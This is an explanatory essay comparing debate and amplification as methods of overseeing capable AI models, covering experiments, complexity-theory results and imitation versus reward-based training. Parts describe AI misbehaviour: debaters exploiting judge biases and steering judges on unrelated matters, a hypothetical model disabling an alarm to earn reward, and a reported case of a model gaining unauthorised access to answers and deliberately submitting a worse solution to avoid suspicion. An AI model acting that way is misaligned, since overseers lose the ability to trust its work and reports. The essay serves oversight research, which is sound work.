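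Kovařík and Carey's model leaves out claims that commit a debater to other claims the judge can check later, although they expect such commitments to be critical to debate's success. Debaters in the prime-counting game commit themselves this way when they make claims about whole ranges of numbers. If they could only reveal whether one number at a time was prime, a debate about 32 numbers might need 32 arguments from one side instead of five challenges.

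### The MNIST experiment

Irving and colleagues tested debate, with and without commitments, on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They first trained the judge, a small neural network, to recognise a digit from only six pixels, or four in a second version, chosen at random from the inked parts of the image.

Both debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing one inked pixel of their choice to the judge. They couldn't falsify a pixel. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. In the main version, both named their digit at the start, and the judge chose whichever of the two fitted the revealed pixels better. The researchers tried all nine possible lies for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them fooled the judge.

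In the version without commitment, the liar won whenever the judge's best guess among all ten digits was wrong, whatever that guess was.

| Pixels revealed | Accuracy with random pixels | Debate without commitment | Debate with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Half the pixels in these debates came from a debater trying to mislead the judge, yet the judge did better than with random pixels. Irving and colleagues suggest that an image usually contains more pixels that convincingly support the true digit than a false one. The debates without commitment are the closest comparison with random pixels, since the judge chooses among ten digits in both. With six pixels, debate alone added 15 percentage points to the judge's accuracy, and commitment added another 14.5. With four pixels, commitment accounted for most of the gain.

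With six pixels and commitment, the honest debater also won more often when the liar went first (90.4%) than when the honest debater did (87.4%). Most of the successful lies were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was easy to pass off as an 8, for example, probably because the rules didn't let the honest debater reveal a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

In this experiment, the debaters' moves came from a search program, not a trained model. It chose each pixel after testing thousands of possible continuations on the judge itself. The results therefore reflect something close to the best possible play against this judge, and they are not evidence that a model would learn to play that well.

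The image experiment is also weak evidence about human judges. The judge was a network with no prior opinions about the images, and it could not misunderstand the debaters' sentences because they didn't use language. Everything they showed it was genuine, but debaters who use language can make things up. The debaters could see more than the judge, whereas debate is meant for models that can also reason better than the judge. The experiment shows that debate can help a weak judge who receives carefully selected true evidence, but it did not test whether people can judge arguments about subjects such as economic policy.

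### Human judges

People tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe, which psychologists call belief bias. This is a particular danger in debate because each debate follows only one line of argument. Alice may accept a premise of Bob's case and so never discuss it, even though the judge thinks it is false. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, or training people to judge better.

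Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes by judges to average out during training. Systematic mistakes are more serious, because a debater can learn to exploit them. There is some evidence that debate can overcome mistaken beliefs. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that people judged claims about unfamiliar science more accurately after reading a debate, but most of the AI judges they tested did not.

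A judge may also have to rule on a subject they don't understand. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. Alice names the line she thinks contains the first mistake, and the debaters narrow their dispute to one logical step. The judge may be able to check that step without knowing what its technical terms mean. The researchers admit readers will probably find this unsettling, since a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical.

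Barnes and her colleagues tried debates in which people who knew physics argued before online workers who knew little about it. When the debaters could write whatever they liked, the dishonest one could evade a criticism by pretending it referred to something else, or by accusing the honest debater of a mistake. The judge had no way to tell which accusation to pursue.

Barnes described two changes to the rules in her interview with Filan. In the first, a debater can give up a small part of its score to choose which point the debate examines next. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can do this several times, because exposing the mistake will earn back more than it gave up, while a dishonest debater keeps losing score without finding a mistake.

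The second change, cross-examination, deals with ambiguous words. In a puzzle about melting icebergs, one debater used "the iceberg" to mean sometimes the ice alone and sometimes the ice plus an air bubble inside it. Cross-examination lets the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made a statement. That copy has no access to the later arguments, so it can't choose the meaning that suits them. Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie depends on rules like these as well as on the judge.

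### Training the debaters

Irving and colleagues describe a cycle that can arise in self-play. Both debaters become honest, then lose the ability to expose lies because they never meet any. When one starts lying again, the other is easy to beat. Playing against older versions of the model may help, but is not guaranteed to.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a language model to solve mathematics problems and criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task well.) They saw no clear sign of a cycle when they pitted debaters from different points in training against each other, which is somewhat reassuring.

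Even stable training would only get close to an equilibrium. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters near the best strategy will sometimes miss an argument but won't deliberately mislead the judge, though they concede that this is far from a solid argument. Buhl and colleagues add that the verdict will be a slightly distorted version of the one the full tree of arguments would give. They can trust it only if small errors in the judge's probabilities don't change the answer. The question about the row of switches doesn't meet this condition, since an error about one switch can reverse the result.

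The most obvious worry is that training a capable model to be as convincing as possible sounds like training it to deceive. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but that would bring back the incentive to agree on a lie. They prefer an adversarial game with short statements, so that manipulating the judge would take several turns and the opponent could point it out. Kovařík and Carey note that a debater might even try threats or bribes, which only need to be believable to work.

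Kenton and colleagues saw a milder form of this. In early runs, the critic won almost every debate by writing longer and longer criticisms, because the judge preferred long text. A word limit solved the problem but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. The researchers think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that an honest debater who wins with a correct answer can still influence the judge on other matters. Any of several true arguments may be enough to win, so the debater can choose among them for reasons unrelated to the question. In a debate about two transit designs, for example, it could support the better design with facts that also turn the judge against a particular contractor. In the paper's mathematical model of debate, a debater could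 reveal a little information about an unrelated matter in each round without hurting its chances of winning, and the total could grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

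## Who chooses the sub-questions, and how far each method can reach

Irving and colleagues compare the two methods by dividing amplification into three roles and looking for the counterpart of each in debate.

| Role | In amplification | In debate |
|---|---|---|
| Answerer, which answers the question | M, trained to copy the team's answers | One debater, trained to win |
| Questioner, which picks the sub-questions | H, or a model trained to copy H's sub-questions | The other debater, trained to win |
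| Checker, which combines or tests the replies | H, or a model trained to copy H's final answers | The judge, or a model trained to predict the judge's verdicts |

In the 2018 amplification experiments, one model, H′, was both questioner and checker. Irving and colleagues separate the roles so they can consider training the questioner as an opponent while the checker still copies the human.

The checker and the judge do similar work, although the checker writes an answer and the judge names a winner. The methods differ more in who chooses the questions. In amplification, a person who questions M about a transit design raises the points that occur to them, while in debate, a debater raises whatever is most likely to defeat the other side. Debate therefore assumes that lying to a human judge is harder than refuting a lie, while amplification assumes that lying is harder than questioning a lie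 when a human has to think of the questions as well as judge the replies.

The same difference applies to material that is too long for the human to read. In amplification, H looks up small parts of a hundred-page design document and passes narrower questions to M, until each question depends on a single fact. In a debate, the debaters choose which passages to show. Irving and colleagues give the example of debating whether a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky supports cosmic inflation, a theory about the early universe. The judge would see only the patches that the debaters reveal. Such a debate works only if the patches are certain to be genuine, since nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge never sees it.

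### Comparing 1,024 destinations

Suppose there are 1,024 possible holiday destinations, and the human, H, can reliably say which of any two is better. In amplification, H can split the list in half, ask M for the best destination in each half, and compare the two replies. M learns to choose between two destinations, then among four, then among eight. Choosing among all 1,024 takes ten levels, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

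A debate needs two statements. Alice names a destination, and Bob names a better one if there is one, so Alice can be sure of winning only if she starts with the best. The judge makes a single comparison, because the debaters have already searched the list. As the number of options grows, amplification needs more levels, but a debate still needs only two statements. A tour with twenty stops and two options at each stop has about a million versions, which would take twenty levels in amplification.

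H could save levels by handling more replies at once. If H can rank 32 destinations, a list of 1,024 needs only two levels. But H must know which options to list, and for many questions nobody has a list. If Bali never occurs to H, H won't ask about it, and neither will a model that learned its questions from H. In a debate, the judge only has to recognise that Bali is better once Bob mentions it. Irving and colleagues see this as an apparent advantage of debate, which can work even when no human could find the right sub-question.

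H can also ask M what to ask next. Christiano and colleagues expect that a very capable M might take over finding useful sub-questions. But M learns to answer "What should I ask next?" as it learns everything else, by copying a team in which H splits the question up, so H still needs some idea of how to look for a good question.

Wei Dai raised a harder case, designing a strong cryptosystem, where one sub-task is to try to break each candidate. He asked whether H would have to be an expert codebreaker to divide that task up, whereas a debate judge would only need to recognise a successful attack. Christiano replied that H could use a split that works for any task: ask M for two solutions, generate a third at random, and keep the best of the three. This puts trial and error inside the tree. It takes about as much computation as RL and, Christiano said, is dangerous in the same way, so he would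 prefer a different split.

Debate is shorter when one counterexample can settle the question, as with the holiday, but not when the answer adds up many small contributions. If Alice gives a false average for 1,024 daily passenger counts, Bob needs ten challenges to lead the judge from the whole list to one false figure, as in the prime-counting game. Irving and colleagues note that even a simple statistic forces a debate to this depth, and that the debaters must also describe each part of the data in a way the judge can follow.

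### Errors deep in the tree

Barnes described debate to Filan as one debater searching the other's tree of arguments for a leaf with a flaw in it. Amplification has no such search, which was Christiano's main argument for debate in 2015. An error deep in an amplification tree may never come up in training, but a strategic debater can steer towards it.

Suppose a question splits into ten sub-questions, each of those into ten more, and so on for six levels. The bottom level holds a million questions, and M gets one of them wrong in a way that changes the answer at the top. Training on that question would correct the mistake, because H can answer it unaided. But if training draws 10,000 questions at random from the bottom level, it has only about a 1% chance of including the faulty one. A debater who knows where the error is can reach it in six choices and win.

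Debaters will keep returning to the same error in later debates until the model stops making it. They also have no reason to pursue mistakes that leave the main answer unchanged, so training concentrates on the ones that change it. All this depends on the opponent knowing where the error is, and it doesn't always know.

Debate is also easier to test with people, because it follows one path and needs only two debaters and a judge. Barnes pointed out that a realistic test of a tree with 30 questions takes 30 people, because nobody in the tree is supposed to know the wider context.

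### Independent copies and partisans

The replies also differ, because a debater defends a side and an independent copy of M does not. Two debaters could give different but accurate figures for how often the bridge in the transit example floods. The one who supports the design with the bridge might count only the floods that closed the bridge, while the opponent might count every time water reached the road.

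The judge therefore has to treat a debater's reply as a claim for the opponent to test. H can use an independent copy's reply immediately, but nobody challenges it unless H thinks to. Asking a second copy is a weak check. The copies don't see each other's work, but they share the same parameters, so the second will often make the same mistake as the first.

### From P to PSPACE

Complexity theory offers a way to compare how far the two methods can reach. It sorts problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their length. Irving and colleagues replace the human with an algorithm H that is slow but never wrong, give the models unlimited computing power, and work out which problems H can answer correctly with their help.

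H runs in polynomial time, meaning it takes at most about nᶜ steps on a question of length n, for some fixed number c. Exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps, is far longer. When n is 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

The problems that H can solve alone make up the class P. Irving and colleagues compare P to supervised learning from an unaided human, in which a model can copy what H does but not go beyond it. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems where a "yes" has a short proof that H can check. One example is whether a large sudoku grid has a solution, since a completed grid is easy to check even if it is hard to find. NP corresponds to RL with a single model, which finds an answer that H then judges.

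Most researchers believe that NP is larger than P. Nobody had proved it by early November 2026, according to *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), an article on the autumn's AI proofs by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. If the two classes were equal, a debate with any fixed number of statements would let H solve only problems in P.

With more statements, debate can reach higher levels of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes. In the table, q is the question, each x or y is a statement by a model, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

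| Statements | The answer is "yes" if | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| n, a fixed number | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) | ΣₙP |
| A number that grows polynomially with the length of q | The same formula, with more statements for longer questions | PSPACE |

The holiday debate has the form of the third row: there is a destination x such that, for every alternative y, H finds x at least as good as y.

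PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include counting the primes in a huge range, playing perfectly in a version of Go with a limited number of turns, and simulating a physical system for an exponential number of steps, provided a full description of the system stays short.

Irving and colleagues' proof that debate reaches all of PSPACE starts from a standard theorem that every PSPACE problem has a formula like the one in the last row, with an H that runs in polynomial time. Alice chooses the statements that follow ∃, and Bob chooses those that follow ∀. Alice can always win if the formula is true, and Bob can always win if it is false, so when both play perfectly, H learns the right answer from who wins.

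The theorem is based on the halving trick from the prime-counting game. Suppose we want to know whether a machine with 20 bits of memory in total finishes with a "yes". The machine has 2²⁰ possible states, or about a million, so if it ever finishes, it does so within that many steps.

1. Alice claims that the machine gets from its starting state, A, to a "yes" state, C, in 2²⁰ steps. (If it finishes early, it stays where it is.)
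2. She states which state, B, it is in halfway through.
3. Bob chooses the half that he thinks is false, either from A to B or from B to C.
4. They divide that half in the same way. After twenty challenges a single step remains, and H checks it.

As with the primes, Bob can always find a false half to challenge when the claim is false, but there may be none when it is true. H judges a claim about a million-step computation by reading twenty short descriptions and checking one step.

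Amplification can solve the same problem by recursion. H asks M which state the machine reaches 2¹⁹ steps after A, and then which state it reaches 2¹⁹ steps after that. This is the permutation task from the 2018 experiments, with the machine's state in place of the number x. The questions twenty levels down are about single steps, which H can work out alone. A tree of questions with polynomial depth and a game of polynomial length are two standard ways to define PSPACE, so Irving and colleagues expect the two methods to have similar capabilities in theory.

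### How much the judge has to read

PSPACE debates may be long, and a human judge's time is limited. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. In their protocol, Alice writes out every step of the calculation that the judge would otherwise have to do, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's result for that step, and the step's two inputs. This comes to log₂ m + 3 bits for a calculation with m steps, or about 23 bits for a million steps.

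A debate judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input, can provably settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a reference text of polynomial length, prepared in advance for each input length. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge provably must read at least log₂ n bits under any protocol.

For an input of n = one million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that the judge must read at least about 20 bits, whatever the problem. If the judge's own calculation takes n² steps instead of n, their formula gives 43 bits, which is still very little to read. But Alice's written calculation may be enormous, and the proof assumes that she can produce it and that Bob can find any mistake in it. The researchers leave open whether debates between real language models need so few checks.

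### Stronger variants

*Weak HCH accesses EXP* (Hubinger, 2020) ranks several training methods by the complexity classes they can reach. A method reaches a class if H can follow a polynomial-time procedure that ensures any model with the best possible training score answers every problem in the class correctly. The proofs establish a minimum reach for each method. Each class in this table includes the ones above it.

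| Class | What it contains | Methods that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Problems that H can solve alone | Copying an unaided human |
| PSPACE | Problems solvable with polynomial memory | Debate |
| EXP | Problems solvable in exponential time | Pure supervised amplification, approval-based amplification, recursive reward modelling, market making |
| NEXP | Problems where a "yes" has a proof of up to exponential length, which a computer can check in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
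| R | Every yes-or-no problem that some program can always settle in a finite time | Pure supervised amplification with pointers, market making with pointers |

Market making, which Hubinger describes in *AI safety via market making*, is his own variation on debate. One model predicts what the human will end up thinking about a question, and another looks for an argument that changes that prediction as much as possible.

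Amplification ranks above debate here because Hubinger found a way for H to handle a machine whose memory is too large to write down. H can't split the computation in half, because that would require writing out the machine's full state at the halfway point. H instead asks what is in a single memory cell j at step i. The answer depends on a few facts about the previous step, and H can ask M for those. Even very large values of i and j are short enough to write down, since a number like a billion has only ten digits.

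But this method needs an extremely deep tree. For a computation of a billion steps, going back one step at a time takes a billion levels, while halving takes thirty. A training loop that built up from the first step would have to learn each level in turn, and small errors could accumulate at every one. If the tree is limited to polynomial depth, as Irving and colleagues assume, amplification reaches PSPACE, the same class as debate.

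Debate without further rules cannot go beyond PSPACE, because a program could find the winner by trying every possible debate in turn, using about as much memory as one transcript. In *Writeup*, an account of their debate research at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain how cross-examination removes this limit.

If a machine's state is too large for the judge to read, Alice can describe the halfway state only loosely. After two rounds, the states at the beginning, middle and end of the disputed stretch are all described loosely. A huge number of exact states may fit the middle description, some consistent with the beginning and others with the end, but none with both. Whichever half Bob challenges, Alice can claim she meant a state that makes that half true.

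With cross-examination, Bob can question a copy of Alice saved at the start of the debate. He might ask for bit 5,000 of the machine's state at step one million. If the copy answers consistently, its answers define a complete history of the machine, although nobody ever writes it out. Bob is a copy of the same model and can predict what Alice would say, so he can find the wrong step in that history and lead the debate to it. If Alice then gives a different value, he shows the judge the copy's answer. Alice is in effect committed to an exponentially long proof of which the judge sees a few bits, and this is how debate reaches NEXP.

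The last row of the table relies on pointers, short labels that stand for stored text of any length. H can pass a label to M and follow it to the part that matters without reading the rest. Hubinger calls the imagined tree of humans "strong HCH" if its members can exchange pointers and "weak HCH" if they can send only ordinary text. With pointers, H can keep track of a machine with unlimited memory. No real computer has unlimited memory, so we can learn little from this result about systems that people could build.

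### What the proofs assume

The H in these proofs has little time but makes no mistakes, whereas human judges make systematic ones. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) identifies these errors as a weak point of debate. A dishonest debater can steer every argument towards a kind of step that people misjudge. In amplification, the same mistake affects only the questions whose trees happen to include that step.

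The proofs also require H to follow the right procedure for each problem. Mathematicians know a procedure for counting primes, but nobody has written one down for choosing a transit system.

Random events are a particular problem for debate. Suppose Alice and Bob argue over a day-by-day simulation of a transit line in which the rainfall is random. Alice could choose a believable amount of rain for each day, so that every step passes the judge's check, and still have the bridge flood far more often than it would in reality. Irving and colleagues can make the theorem hold by fixing the random numbers as part of the question, but they doubt a real model could learn to play that version. In amplification, an independent copy of M asked to simulate one typical day has no reason to pick rain that favors either design.

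Unlimited computing power is the least realistic assumption. One reader of Hubinger's comparison argued that no physical machine can solve problems outside P, so real models will never behave like the perfect ones in the proofs, and safety arguments about perfect models do not cover them. Another reader replied that P is only a stand-in for what a human can do, and that it is much less plausible that no machine could solve problems humans cannot. Irving and colleagues likewise call their results analogies and do not expect practical systems to solve all of PSPACE. They take the results to show that human feedback need not be what limits a model.

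In debate, H can rely on the outcome only if the models play perfectly, and no proof guarantees that training will produce perfect play. A judge who can't rely on an opponent's best efforts can verify only answers to problems in NP. The results for pure supervised amplification likewise assume a model that matches Amp(M) exactly, and no proof guarantees that training will produce one.

Cross-examination may make training harder still. It gives a debater a reason to be unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own saved copies, even though all of them are the same model. Barnes and colleagues suspected that the resulting game has no equilibrium for training to find. Their judges also assume that one of the debaters is completely honest. This assumption may be enough to make honesty the best strategy, but a model that still lies often might get no extra reward for lying slightly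 less, so training might not move it towards honesty.

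## Copying the overseer or winning its approval

In practice, training produces neither a perfect copy nor a perfect debater, so it matters how each goes wrong. A model that copies its overseer imperfectly may miss the part of the answer that mattered, while a model trained to win approval may find answers that the overseer rates highly only by mistake. Debate shares the second problem, although pointing out such mistakes can help the opponent win.

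Christiano came to favour a mixture of imitation and RL, while Hubinger argued for trying imitation first.

### When the copy is only approximate

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano considers a "copycat", a system that predicts what its user would do and then does it. This is appealing because the system should never do anything the user wouldn't do. If the user is bad at a task, a model can help them demonstrate it, which is the idea behind Amp(M).

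Copying becomes a problem when the copycat can't do the task the way the user does. Christiano imagines a robot that learns to stack blocks from a person. The person succeeds in 95% of attempts, taking about three seconds, and knocks the pile over in the rest. The robot can knock the blocks over just as the person does, but it needs ten seconds to stack them.

A robot that always stacks slowly never does what the person does, whereas one that always fails matches the person 5% of the time. The best imitation, by this measure, is to fail every time. KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, leads to the same conclusion. If p(x) is the robot's probability of doing x and h(x) is the person's, then

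KL(p‖h) = Σₓ p(x) ln(p(x)/h(x)).

This is ln(1/0.05), or about 3, for the robot that always fails. It is infinite for a robot that ever stacks slowly, because the person never does that, even though the trainer wants slow, successful stacking.

The supervised loss in the 2018 experiments measures the distance in the other direction. It is high when M gives a low probability to something the team wrote, so a limited model tends to spread probability over many answers, including some that nobody gave. Neither measure indicates which features of the answer M must get right. In Christiano's other example, a robot almost reproduces the movement of picking up a glass, but a small error in the position of its gripper may leave the glass on the table.

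Amplification makes an exact copy especially unlikely, since M always has to match a team that includes M and a person. Christiano also thinks copying an expert exactly is usually much harder than doing the expert's task. To copy H's advice on a transit system, M has to predict both which design H would recommend and which of many equally good wordings H would choose.

Writing the answer one symbol at a time raises a further difficulty for a model that copies H. H can easily pick two large prime numbers, multiply them, and write down the product followed by the primes. But a model that learns to write the same text from left to right has to predict the primes from the product, which is far harder than multiplying them. A model rewarded for any correct text of this kind can instead choose products whose factors it already knows.

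Christiano responded by going back to maximising an objective. A system could infer a person's goals from their behaviour and pursue them, or it could maximise a rater's score for how well it reproduced the intended behaviour. He called this the only response that anyone really understood at the time, though he still thought direct imitation was worth trying to repair.

### Breaking a cipher the overseer cannot break

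Wei Dai asked about the cryptosystem to find out what RL adds. If the overseer has to demonstrate how to break a cipher, M will learn only the techniques the overseer knows, unless amplification somehow produces new ones.

Christiano's all-purpose split, in which H keeps the best of two solutions from M and one random candidate, can invent solutions by repetition. In the first round M has not yet learned anything, so H keeps the random candidate and M learns to produce something equally good. H is in effect choosing among three random candidates in the second round, seven in the third and fifteen in the fourth. If M copied perfectly and its two solutions were independent, its answer after n rounds would be as good as the best of 2ⁿ − 1 random candidates. Twenty rounds would be equivalent to searching about a million candidates, although H would never compare more than three at a time.

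A search on this scale can find an unexpected attack on a cipher, but it can also find a candidate that only fools H. The risk is small with ciphers, because recovering the message is a reliable test, but serious when H has to compare plans for a transit system. An RL algorithm that selected candidates would pose the same risk.

Christiano accepts that trying things and seeing what works is sometimes the only possible strategy. Designers would then need to make the search safer, either by restricting the candidates it considers or by improving how H evaluates them. He thinks they must solve this problem whichever training signal they use.

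One reader of his work argued that a search inside the tree is still likely to be safer, because the overseer who starts it knows the situation and can decide how many candidates to try and which kinds to avoid. The designer of an RL algorithm has to choose precautions in advance, and the algorithm applies the same ones everywhere.

William Saunders, who also took part in these discussions, wanted to use imitation wherever H can split a problem without a search, and approval only where necessary. But he worried that many problems would need a search, including finding better ways to split questions than people already use.

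Christiano and Ought, a non-profit that ran experiments on dividing up tasks, moved from imitation to approval-based training. Saunders gave two practical reasons for using RL. With limited computing power, finding an answer the overseer approves of may be much easier than imitating the overseer, and developers can use other people's progress in RL. Christiano's main concern was competitiveness, meaning that a safe model should be about as capable as models built without the same precautions. He could not see how a purely supervised model would keep up unless RL turned out to add nothing.

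A reader found this puzzling. Developers usually choose RL because they have no expert to copy, ratings cost less than demonstrations, or they want the model to outperform its teacher. None of these reasons seems to apply if the amplified overseer can already demonstrate the work at the desired level. Christiano's objections to exact copying partly explain the choice, since a good demonstration is of limited use to a model that can't reproduce it.

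### What the overseer needs to know

Christiano illustrates the danger of reward with a model that protects a computer network. The owner can't observe every attack, so they reward the model whenever no attack seems to have happened. The model therefore searches for actions that will lead the owner to conclude "I wasn't attacked", which could mean either stopping the attackers or disabling the alarm.

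The owner would not make this mistake if they knew what the model knew. Christiano calls the problem of ensuring that the overseer has this knowledge "informed oversight". It is demanding because the overseer has to know everything the model knows about its own output, and being cleverer than the model in general does not guarantee that.

An obvious remedy is to give a low rating to any action that the overseer doesn't understand. Christiano has two objections:

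- Some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. If the overseer rejects them all, the model can't use much of what it has learned, and a less cautious developer's model will outperform it.
- Every action has some consequences that the overseer understands and others that they don't, so no clear set of fully understood actions exists.

Asking the model to explain itself helps but isn't enough. The overseer also needs to hear why an action might be bad, which is a reason to move towards debate. And a model may have learned something from a complicated pattern in its training data that it can't put into words. The overseer could study the same data but might not find the pattern.

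*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case that Anthropic documented in one of its Claude Mythos models. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Someone who saw only the solution would have had little reason for concern.

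The model wrote down its reasoning in that case, but models do not always do so. Anthropic used a monitor that reads a model's internal activity and, in about 5% of the RL episodes it sampled, found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of being graded. These signs appeared even when the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

Consulting a well-informed overseer may also take a lot of resources. Christiano notes that if it takes ten times as many as running the model, training can include ratings for fewer than one in ten of the model's outputs. The model then has to learn from the rest without ratings.

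Imitation makes informed oversight less urgent because M gets no reward for misleading anybody. Christiano thought this oversight was still necessary because the overseer has to check that the trained model really is copying and has no other aims. This is largely why he saw little to gain from avoiding RL, since he expected to have to solve the hardest part of the problem either way.

### Keeping the search close to imitation

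A designer can combine the two signals by training one model to imitate and then using RL to improve it, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. Let π₀(a) be the imitating model's probability of giving answer a, and r(a) the overseer's rating. RL then looks for a new set of probabilities, π, that maximises

E[r(a)] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where E stands for the average over the answers the model gives and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution makes π(a) proportional to π₀(a)e^(r(a)/β), so each answer becomes more likely as its rating rises, but an answer that the imitating model would never give stays at zero.

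Suppose the imitating model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a manipulative transit recommendation. The overseer would rate it one point higher than the honest ones, which all have the same rating. The chance of manipulation after RL depends heavily on β:

| β | Chance of the manipulative answer |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% |

Halving the penalty from 0.1 to 0.05 makes a rare failure almost certain. To choose a safe value, the designer would have to know how badly the most misleading answer could fool the overseer, which an uninformed overseer doesn't know.

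Small details of the reward also affect how far a model drifts. In one experiment in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained on the sum of its scores for each token (a short piece of text) learned to write only about 30 characters and reached a KL divergence of 0.91 from its starting point. When trained on the average score per token instead, it wrote about 79 characters and reached only 0.14.

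A related method, quantilising, chooses at random from the imitating model's best-rated answers, such as the top 1%. No answer can then be more than a hundred times as likely as it was under the imitating model, so the manipulative recommendation has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance. But good answers that the imitating model would hardly ever produce also remain unlikely. Christiano thought such limits were tricky but might help. He did not see them as a substitute for fixing the overseer's weaknesses, since a competitive system would also need to search for highly rated actions after training.

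In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, the human changes their behaviour to make it easier to copy. The scheme has three participants: Hugh, a person; Arthur, the model in training; and Eva, a second model. Hugh and Arthur each attempt the task, and Eva guesses who made each attempt. Hugh and Arthur each try to pass for the other, but Hugh must always complete the task.

This solves the problem with the blocks. Eva can easily tell a three-second stack from anything the robot does, so Hugh slows down to ten seconds, which gives the robot a successful example it can match. If the robot fails, Eva can tell that the attempt wasn't Hugh's, because Hugh never fails.

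Eva and Arthur play a zero-sum game, as two debaters do, but Eva has to guess whether Arthur or Hugh produced an attempt. If she is right, she scores 1 and Arthur scores −1, and if she is wrong, the scores are reversed. Arthur therefore gains nothing by making his work look better than Hugh's. Only Hugh chooses actions for their effects on the world, when he decides how to do the task. An action with catastrophic results would also be a strong sign that Arthur produced it, provided Eva could recognise such results.

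Once Arthur is trained, he normally acts unchecked. Occasionally the system pauses before carrying out his action. Hugh then studies the situation without seeing what Arthur chose, asks Eva what she expects, and proposes his own action, which Eva compares with Arthur's.

Arthur can learn only what he and Hugh can both do in the same way. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur won't learn to move at all. The result may be weaker than either participant, so the scheme needs something like amplification to build on it. Hugh also has to understand how Eva tells him and Arthur apart, or he won't know what to change. Experiments with generative adversarial networks, a similar technique in which one model generates examples and another tries to spot the fakes, suggest that Arthur and Eva need to stay roughly equal in ability.

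### The case for staying with imitation

Hubinger's argument for imitation starts from what a perfectly trained model would be like. He calls a loss function "outer aligned at optimum" if every model with the best possible score is at least trying to do what people want, even if it sometimes makes mistakes. Real models never reach that score, but the property is useful because developers keep training models to get closer to it. If a loss function matches the developers' goals only at today's level of ability, improving the score further may eventually work against those goals.

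A perfectly trained imitator would reproduce HCH, the unlimited tree of people. HCH may have problems, but researchers can reason about what the people in it would do. Perfectly trained approval-based amplification would instead produce a tree in which people alternate with models, and each model tries to win the approval of those who will rate it. People already game one another's approval constantly, so Hubinger does not consider this tree safe.

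Debate was meant to reduce this kind of gaming, but he is not convinced that it does. Some false claims are easier to argue for than true ones, perhaps because they are more stirring or have fewer points an opponent can attack. His deeper objection is that nobody knows what perfect debate looks like. To be confident in debate, researchers would have to analyse superhuman play in a game where the moves can be any text and a person judges.

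H could try to turn approval into imitation by rating how close M's answer is to H's own, perhaps writing that answer first. Hubinger doubts that this would work, because H still reads M's answer before rating it, and reading it may change how H thinks about the comparison.

One commenter objected that no loss function based only on outputs meets Hubinger's definition, because for any harmless model with a perfect score, one could imagine another that hacks its computer before giving the same answers. The objection is correct and applies to rewards as well, so the argument for imitation needs a further check on how the model works inside, such as confirming that the model is short-sighted.

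Hubinger responds to the worry about competitiveness by arguing that imitating written answers is a language-modelling task, so amplification benefits from every general improvement in language models. Developers can also concentrate training on the questions that matter most. This weakens Christiano's case in practice, since a better language model comes closer to the target. But the target is a human who consults the model, so it improves as the model does, and the model still can't copy it exactly.

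### Does RL teach models to please their graders?

If RL made models care about the tasks themselves, approval would be a safer training signal than its critics fear. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, tested whether models instead learn to care about the grader, the person or program that scores their work. They call a model reward-seeking if it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

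Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a game-playing model that drove a boat in circles to earn points in an unintended way. The model was reward hacking, but it had no concept of reward. In his opposite example, a model seeks reward without hacking it. It considers cheating on a coding test but decides against it because a grader would probably notice.

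Because a reward-seeker may behave perfectly while the grader rewards good behaviour, the team had to create a conflict. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe the method:

1. Language models write thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, about what two parties prefer. In one set, the grader prefers one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another.
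2. A second set of documents swaps the two preferences.
3. Each set is used to train a separate copy of the model being tested.
4. Both copies do the same tasks. If f is a style, G the grader and D the other party, the grader gap is the rate of f when G prefers it and D does not, minus the rate of f when D prefers it and G does not.

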